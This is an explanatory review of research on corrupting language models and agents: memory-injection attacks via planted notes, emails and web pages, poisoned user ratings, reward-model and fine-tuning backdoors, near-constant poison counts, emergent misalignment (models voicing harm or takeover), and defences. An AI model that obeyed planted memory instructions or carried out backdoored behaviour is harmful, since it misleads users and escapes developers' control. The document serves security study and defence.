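Saved notes and user ratings can both keep influencing a quiz assistant's answers after the conversation that produced them has ended.

### False notes in a quiz agent

Sakib and Das, who defined steering gain, built an agent that answers four-option questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. A planning step determines whether the model answers immediately or first consults reference material, solved examples or its saved notes. The researchers recorded the agent's answers, then tried to change them in three ways.

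First, they planted false or misleading statements in the notes, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Second, they showed the agent five solved questions whose answer was always C. Third, they let the agent answer and then gave it feedback, approving the answer if it was C and otherwise urging the agent to reconsider in favour of C. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of questions, out of 266 for each model.

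| Model | Answers changed by false notes | C answers at first | C answers after five examples | C answers after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Gemma2-9B | 20 | 35 | 38 | 56 |
| Phi3-14B | 57 | 31 | 42 | 53 |

The paper reports that false notes changed 82 of 1,064 answers, or 7.80%. But 82 would be 7.7%, and the rates for the individual models and subjects imply a total of 83, so one of the published figures is slightly wrong. The differences between models matter more than the average. Phi3-14B changed 34% of its cybersecurity answers, while GPT-5.4 mini changed less than 1% in every subject.

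These counts include every changed answer, whether or not the agent switched to the false one. The study has no second run with clean notes to show how many answers change by chance. The number of chance changes must be close to zero for GPT-5.4 mini but could be larger for Phi3-14B.

The five examples had little effect on three of the models. Phi3-14B gave 11 more C answers, but up to about seven of them could have been corrections, because it chose C only 31 times at first and C was the right answer to about 38 questions. That estimate comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which chose C 38 times and got all but three of the 266 questions right. After feedback, Gemma2-9B and Phi3-14B each chose C well over 50 times, so each must have given at least a dozen wrong C answers.

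Feedback was the stronger method, but the experiment doesn't show that its effect lasts. The feedback was in the prompt when the agent answered the question again, so this tested pushback within a conversation.

### Planting records by asking questions

An attacker who can only ask questions may still be able to write to an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) introduced such an attack, called MINJA, against agents whose users all share one memory. Each record in the memory holds a question, the agent's reasoning and the result. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples, so the attack relies on in-context learning.

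The attacker asks ordinary questions about one subject, such as a patient, and adds a false reason to treat that subject as a different one. The agent repeats the false reason in its reasoning and saves the record. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the added text. The agent keeps making the same substitution because it retrieves its earlier records as examples. By the end, the memory contains normal-looking questions paired with wrong reasoning, and the agent is likely to retrieve these records when another user asks about the same subject.

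On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions led the agent to produce the intended reasoning, and the agent mishandled 76.8% of the victim's later questions. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for an agent searching one set of hospital records to 98.9% for a shopping agent. A multiple-choice agent gave the attacker's answer to 68.9% of 90 questions. In that test, the attack aimed to shift the answer four letters along the alphabet whenever a certain term appeared. With options A to D, the shifted letter isn't one of the choices, so a user would notice it more easily than a wrong answer that is. The agent's accuracy on unrelated questions also fell by 10 percentage points.

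The shopping and multiple-choice agents started with empty memories, and the hospital agents with only four records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on a hospital agent that already had a few correct records, using one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. The table shows how often the agent returned the wrong patient's data.

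| Records before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct ones | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six correct ones | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct ones | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the agent retrieved three records, most attempts failed because of the correct records about the targeted patient, though these were only two of the six correct records. Doubling the number of attack questions from two to four made no clear difference. Retrieving more records helped the attacker, because planted records that ranked below the correct ones also reached the context.

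The correct records seem to have protected the two models in different ways. With GPT-4o mini, they mostly kept the agent from retrieving the planted records. The agent ranked records by how few characters they differed from the new question, which favoured records that named only the targeted patient. Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly all of the planted instructions but still followed the correct examples, as the odds formula predicts when honest examples outweigh dishonest ones.

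Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital system with very many records. The original study, by Dong and colleagues, supports this only in part. When they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but it stayed above 80% on a second set and for the shopping agent. They suggest that questions in the first set are short and alike, so ordinary records compete more closely with planted ones. A large memory may therefore offer little protection to a patient or product that few people have asked about. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a filter for agent memory, gives a formal bound on how ordinary records dilute the effect of planted ones.

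Keeping a separate memory for each user would block MINJA unless the attacker got into the victim's account. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a later attack, *InjecMEM*, that needs only one interaction to steer later answers on a topic toward a chosen output. They report that answers to other questions are unaffected. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that spreads its influence over several tasks. Each task leaves a record that looks harmless, but the records cause harm in combination, so checking them one at a time would be a poor defence.

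### From a stored note to a changed action

Many attackers can't talk to the agent, but they can write an email or a web page that it will read. For the attack to work, the agent has to store the planted text, retrieve it during a later task and act on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured each step separately. They added an instruction to one tool result in the first task of a sequence, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems.

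| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals the agent acted on | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Graphiti stored the planted text as reliably as A-MEM, but the text affected fewer than half as many tasks with Graphiti, which retrieves short statements of fact and often left the planted text out of them. A high storage rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack works. When a second model revised the planted text using results from trial runs, the share of affected tasks rose to between 9% and 46%.

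An attacker's single planted text can also multiply in the agent's memory. If the agent acts on the text, its record of that task may repeat the instruction, and the agent can retrieve both in later tasks. With A-MEM, in about 40% of the tasks where the agent retrieved planted material, at least some of it was copies written after the original. With the revised text, the figure was about 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching records make an instruction look like an established requirement.

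Existing memories weakened this attack too. In a test that mixed tasks from four areas of work, adding about 50 ordinary conversations to memory beforehand lowered the share of affected tasks to between 0% and 5.3% for every system. A low rate per task can still add up over a run, and with Memora the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of runs.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, report much higher rates for office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The rates differ partly because Yang and colleagues counted every later task, relevant or not, while Torres and colleagues tested a single later request that the planted message was written to match.

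The same assistants also look far more vulnerable than the quiz agent, although both studies included GPT-5.4 mini. A likely reason is that the quiz agent's false notes contradicted facts the model had learned in training. A message saying that a colleague has a new email address contradicts nothing the model has learned, and the memory may be its only source for the address. If so, planted notes are most dangerous for private or recent facts, which are also what people most want an assistant to remember.

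Repetition can affect what an agent stores. When a conversation gets too long, some agents summarise it and save the summary. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) repeated a false message across the material an agent was reading, sometimes in different words, so that the agent would treat it as important when summarising. They tested two agent programs, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saved the message 85% of the time and later acted on 70% of the saved messages, or about 60% of all attempts. OpenClaw saved it 45% of the time and acted on 11% of those, or about 5% of all attempts.

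Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and puts its notes into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves its notes only when the model searches them. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for saving alone, so their averages of 67% for HERMES and 34% for OpenClaw don't measure the same thing as MINJA's 76.8%.

OpenClaw did much worse in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Once it had saved a planted rule from outside content, it followed the rule in a new session 75% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so 59% to 63% of the time. These rates exclude cases in which the agent didn't save the rule. The task also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the researchers restored OpenClaw's notes directly into its workspace. These conditions and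 the different models may explain why OpenClaw's rate was so much higher than the one Dash and colleagues found.

A smaller experiment in the same study included a proper control and counted every case. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, looked at a web page containing a seller's image and later ranked products in a new session. The agent made the attacker's choice 40% of the time when the image contained a planted instruction and 2.5% of the time when it didn't. In separate tests, four unrelated sessions between the planting and the final task only partly reduced the effect.

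Users may have trouble noticing such changes. In about 56% of the main experiment's cases with a saved rule, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no visible sign of trouble, such as repeated or contradictory steps. Wang and colleagues give the example of an expense summary that is complete but names the wrong company to be paid.

### How a rating becomes a changed answer

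Ratings, unlike notes, affect answers only through training. Preference tuning can use them with or without a separate reward model.

In the older method, the developer trains a reward model, which reads a question and a reply and predicts how highly people would rate the reply. The chat model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly from the ratings. For each rated reply, they compare the model being trained with a fixed copy of the original:

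*r* = log(probability of the reply under the new model ÷ its probability under the original)

At the start, the two models are identical and *r* is 0. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses ratings of single replies, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in a chat product. It raises *r* for approved replies and lowers it for disapproved ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies and widens the gap in *r* between the preferred and rejected replies. In both methods, the adjustment shrinks once *r* has moved far in the desired direction, which limits how much one rating can change the model.

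A user can rate only what the model writes. Suppose the quiz assistant answers C with probability *p* and gives the honest answer otherwise. The user can then approve C in only a share *p* of attempts. Each approval raises the log-odds of C by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, since an answer that is already almost certain has little room to rise. The average increase per attempt is therefore roughly proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. An attacker gains the most per attempt when the model is evenly split between the two answers.

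### LLM Hypnosis

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, built an attack based on this principle, using an invented animal called a wag. A simulated user gives the model two sentences and asks it to pick one at random. One sentence describes the wag as a real African animal, and the other denies that it is a recognised species. The user approves the reply if the model picks the false sentence and disapproves otherwise. In the stronger version, the prompt ends with the plain question of what a wag is.

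After training, the researchers ask about wags without the request to choose at random. The false answer can still become more likely because the model processes both prompts with the same weights. Training that makes the false answer more likely after one request about wags will also affect answers to other requests about wags, to the extent that the model represents the requests similarly. Including the plain question in the rated prompt makes the representations more similar.

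The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO. The training set had 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary ratings. In the test, the model chose between a true and a false statement about the invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% when the rated prompts had included the plain question. Its score on a short general knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so routine testing wouldn't have revealed the change.

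A model that picks at random between two options scores 50%. The rise to 51% is large, but the model could have become unsure about wags, or learned to choose at random between two statements, without adopting the false belief. The 65% result is better evidence that the model came to favor the attacker's answer. A control in which the user approved both sentences equally often would show how much of the rise came from the random-choice format.

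The attack also worked on false financial news, such as an invented fall in the stock market. The model chose the false statement 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. The number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter more than their share of the data, as later work on poisoned fine-tuning data also suggests. One determined user could supply a hundred ratings, provided the developer trains on them all.

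The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it would in most real conversations. Asked an open question about the invented animals or the false news, it went back to its original kind of answer, even after training on up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, 16% of the answers contained the false content, but half of the examples were poisoned, a larger share of the ratings than an ordinary user could supply.

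When the researchers wrote the poisoned examples directly, without the random choice, 93% of answers to open questions contained the falsehood, so preference tuning itself doesn't seem to be the limit. The model apparently applied what it learned from the random-choice prompts to similar two-option questions but not to open ones.

Insecure code was an exception. After the standard attack, with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended programs turned off a security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to shift its preference, whereas the wag attack had to make it assert something new. If so, an answer letter such as C should be easier to promote than an invented fact, but they didn't test answer letters.

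DPO also gave weak results. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones, but they don't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or a rise over the untrained model. They describe these results as comparable to KTO's, although 11% is far below 51% or 65% in either case. The vulnerability may therefore depend heavily on the training method.

They trained only models with 7 billion parameters and did not test any company's actual training system. They also asked GPT-5 to make the random choice, and it produced the false answer 43% of the time, close to the even split the attack needs. This shows that a user could collect suitable replies from a more capable model, but not whether the ratings would survive the company's filtering and change its next model.

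### Poisoning a reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied the older method, which uses a separate reward model. Their attacker is a paid rater who wants to plant a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The rater writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful of two replies as better. If the attack works, adding the word to any request gets a harmful answer, while the model behaves safely without it.

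The researchers trained Llama 2 models on a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and varied how many were poisoned. With clean data, the smaller reward model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the safer reply the higher score in 73% of test pairs. For requests containing the secret word, that share fell to 43% when 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) were poisoned, and to 30% when 4% were, so the model favoured the more harmful reply in most of these cases. Its accuracy on ordinary requests didn't fall.

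The chat model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, and this was true for both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker poisoned requests on only one harmful topic, or if reinforcement learning went through the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker in the second case. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker.

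One reason for the gap is that the attacker loses control after the first stage. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own replies, and a model that starts out mostly safe rarely writes a harmful one for a corrupted reward model to reward. LLM Hypnosis avoids this problem because the user's prompt supplies the false sentence and the approved reply goes straight into training.

The attack barely worked on DPO, which is also a direct method, so the presence or absence of a reward model is not enough to explain which training is vulnerable. The two attackers also had very different goals. Getting a model to make one false claim about a single subject is a smaller change than getting it to give harmful answers to any request. Narrowing the backdoor to one topic lowered the number of poisoned comparisons it needed, which fits this explanation.

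The studies also seem to disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more. Rando and Tramèr favour the share, because training twice on data that was 3% poisoned was less effective than training once on data that was 5% poisoned, even though it involved more poisoned prompts in total. But repeating an example isn't the same as adding a new one, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that 100 poisoned ratings still worked among 10,000 clean ones. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the number and the share separately while keeping the target and training method the same.

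Rando and Tramèr's estimate also depends on how the developer collects and uses ratings. They assumed that the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies, that nobody checks the ratings for sabotage, and that the developer reuses the same prompts for reinforcement learning. If a second person rated the replies, an attacker could no longer both insert the trigger and approve the reply. That is practical with paid raters, but in a public chat product the person who writes the prompt normally also rates the reply.

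## Experiments with fine-tuning access

A fine-tuning customer writes both the questions and the answers, whereas a user who rates answers can reward only what the model already writes. The provider then trains a copy of the model to reproduce the customer's answers. Because the service is meant to teach a model the answers a customer prefers, the customer can get a copy that always answers C without defeating a safeguard. Researchers have therefore mostly studied whether fine-tuning also removes refusals, how few examples can change a model, and what else the training changes.

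### What the customer controls

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each training example was a short conversation with a system message, a user's message and the reply the customer wanted. OpenAI ran the training, kept the weights hidden and gave the customer access to the fine-tuned model. The only training setting the customer could choose was the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Someone who has a model's published weights controls every other part of training too, including how much each step changes the weights and when to stop.

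Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a sum over all the examples:

loss = −Σ log P(target reply given the system message and the question)

The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Each adjustment is called a gradient step and usually uses a batch of several examples.

In the quiz, each fine-tuning example that pairs a question with the answer C raises the log-odds of C by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the current probability of C. For a rated attempt, the average increase is roughly proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 1%, these values are 0.99 and about 0.01, so by this rough measure a fine-tuning example raises the log-odds a hundred times as much as a rated attempt. The advantage is greatest for answers the model would almost never give.

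After fine-tuning the model on the examples, the customer doesn't need to include them in the prompt, so a filter that checks the prompt has only an ordinary question to examine.

### Ten harmful examples, or none

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each fine-tuned model 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got the highest score.

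| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system message, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps for Llama 2. Ten examples can't teach a model how to carry out crimes in 11 categories, so the training must mainly have made the model give out information it had already learned.

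The harmless data did less damage, but a customer with no bad intentions would have no reason to check for any. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Larger gradient steps and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

Adding safety examples helped but did not restore the original behaviour. Mixing 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the fine-tuning data was Alpaca, 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

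### The first words of a reply

Why can five gradient steps undo so much safety training? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, propose that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation given that opening)

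Suppose the two factors are 0.8 and 0.9 before safety training, so the model gives a harmful reply 72% of the time. If training reduces only the first factor, to 0.01, the rate falls to 0.9%. The model then looks safe, but fine-tuning can bring the harmful replies back by restoring only the opening.

The chat version of Llama 2 7B began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. When the version without safety training was given a refusal as the start of its reply, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. A refusal at the start is thus almost enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The two versions' next-token probabilities, compared at each position in a harmful answer, differed most over the first few tokens.

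Fine-tuning also had its largest effect on the probabilities of the response's opening tokens. As Llama 2 was trained on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

These observations fit the explanation, but two interventions test it more directly. In one, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When they supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give a harmful answer 51.5% of the time before this training and 2.9% of the time afterwards. The retrained model also lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its training.

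The other intervention added a penalty to fine-tuning that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of a reply and weakly discouraged changes to later ones. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma 7B's was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. The models still learned most of the material in the harmless datasets, although Llama 2 scored 37.4% on school mathematics problems instead of 41.7%. These results suggest that safety depends more on the first few tokens of a reply than on the rest. A provider that runs the fine-tuning could use this method, but someone who fine-tunes published weights can leave the penalty out.

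Later work suggests that the shallowness lies more in models' behavior than in their internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful replies and examined the models' internal activations at that point. These activations distinguished harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the replies got longer. Training can also affect later parts of a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference tuning suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO did on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

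### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

In the experiments so far, the attacker supplied all or much of the data. An outsider who slips poisoned examples into someone else's training set controls much less of it. The studies of poisoned ratings did not settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately, both in fine-tuning and in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training.

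For pretraining, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. For each configuration, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training data, and they trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

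The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in each model. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack's success had depended on this percentage, the larger model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents.

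Producing gibberish is easy to learn, so the team also tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing them densely into a few batches made them somewhat less effective, perhaps because the model then took fewer gradient steps on them.

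The fine-tuning experiments come closest to the attacks in this section. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, with total datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted curve:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but the data make a strong effect of dataset size unlikely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service, showed the same pattern. For the switch to German, it needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

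As in LLM Hypnosis, the clean examples probably do little to cancel the poisoned ones, here because they don't contain the trigger. If an attacker wanted the quiz assistant to answer C to every question, every honest example would counteract the attack, and the share of poisoned examples would probably matter more. Souly and colleagues tested only behaviours with a trigger.

Training settings also mattered. With larger gradient steps, the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed in a set of 1,000 fell from 90 to 20. On Llama, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the set. When placed at the end, they worked only if there were about 100 or more, and when placed at the beginning, they mostly lost their effect during the clean training that followed.

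Continued clean training also weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, but slowly, and the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. Training on direct counterexamples removed the backdoor much faster. Because a finished chatbot has gone through a lot of further training, the experiments don't show that an outsider could corrupt one by planting 250 web pages. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviours may take more examples.

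### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, whereas a backdoor is meant to leave everything else unchanged. In the original case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The copy then gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including some about harming people or taking over the world. A second copy, trained on secure code, did not, which ties the effect to the insecure content rather than to fine-tuning on code in general.

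The best-known misalignment rate, about 20%, came from eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out this difference and repeat the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. They measure misalignment as the gap between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code, which excludes any damage that both kinds of training cause.

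The effect reappeared in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. Misalignment correlated with model size (0.67), but the correlation comes largely from a few models above 200 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate.

All 12 models became misaligned on the same test after training on reckless medical advice, so the low rate for insecure code doesn't mean that small models would stay aligned after training on other narrow datasets. Some of this misalignment is expected, because the test includes questions about safety and harm, which bad medical advice directly concerns.

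Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's service doesn't provide intermediate copies, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein used much smaller gradient steps, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. For medical advice, no stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task performance.

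Early stopping is useful to a customer with flawed data, but an attacker has no reason to stop early. It may also hide some of the misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites similar results for three other remedies, which lowered the rate of misalignment, although some of it reappeared in particular contexts, including harmless ones.

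In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effects of fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset spread through ordinary generalization and are strongest on questions that resemble the training data. A popular alternative explanation is that the model takes on an "evil persona". Before any fine-tuning, Li, Dai and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations for the training prompts and for 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt was from the training average. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, with models that included Qwen3.5-27B, the correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73. In the same models without the harmful fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

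That correlation probably overstates how well one could predict a single answer. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out individual variation, and it uses the network layer that gave the best result. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) independently found that activations from before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would get worse answers afterwards.

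Li, Dai and colleagues also changed the format of datasets while keeping their content, for instance by turning medical questions into code to complete. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If a single evil persona caused the misalignment, it should not depend so much on formatting. Earlier work had found that models trained on different bad datasets changed internally in nearly the same direction. This held for medical and financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but not for medical advice and insecure code, with a similarity of −0.04.

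Superficial features can also mislead researchers about recovery. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of a difference in the length of the replies. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Broad misbehaviour is an unwelcome side effect for someone who wants the model to give one false answer, because it makes the tampering easier to notice. The distance results suggest checking questions close to the training data first.

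### What providers allow and check

OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages, with the final cut-off in January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The company does not give a reason there. It also set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used for much of the evidence above.

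Microsoft, by contrast, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in February 2026 for customers already using the models, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the training data, add safety examples, test the fine-tuned model and filter its output. Attackers can make harmful training sets look harmless, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-4 in which such an attack got past all four measures.

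In 2023, OpenAI's screening did not stop any of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi, Zeng and colleagues submitted, although GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harm score when they used it as a judge. They reported this to OpenAI before publishing, so the screening may have changed since. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior if the tester doesn't know what triggers it. They trained another copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, and it gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and 63.3% of requests with it.

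The provider's main advantage is that it controls the training. *Antibody* (2026) proposes a defence that uses this control. It assumes that a customer's data may contain harmful examples, by accident or on purpose, and that the provider must limit their effect without harming performance on the customer's legitimate task. The penalty on changes to the first five tokens is based on the same assumptions.

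### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Developers who publish weights have no such control, so any protection has to be in the weights already. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain two methods. The first, called TAR, repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the original weights so that the model would still refuse afterwards. In outline, it minimises

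harmfulness after the simulated attack + *λ* × loss of ordinary ability

where *λ* sets how much weight ordinary ability gets. The second method, SEAM, tries to make an attack backfire. It arranges the weights so that a gradient step toward harmful answers is also a step away from general competence, and an attacker ends up with a model that is of little use.

Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues found that simpler attacks without further training raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They conclude that the protected models still contain the harmful knowledge and have only become less likely to use it. The protection also tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

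Fine-tuning attacks also still work. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defences. For most attacks, it searched over 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Smaller trials on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so these larger models were no safer.

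Of the published defences, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12 on Llama 3 8B. But before any attack, the defended model scored 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the original. The team also applied seven defences themselves. Four left average harmfulness on two chat models within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others nearly destroyed the Llama models' general ability, and attacks still brought harmfulness to at least 0.70.

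Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. The choice of attack explains part of this gap. A defence that holds against one training configuration may fail against another, and an attacker with the weights can keep trying different configurations.

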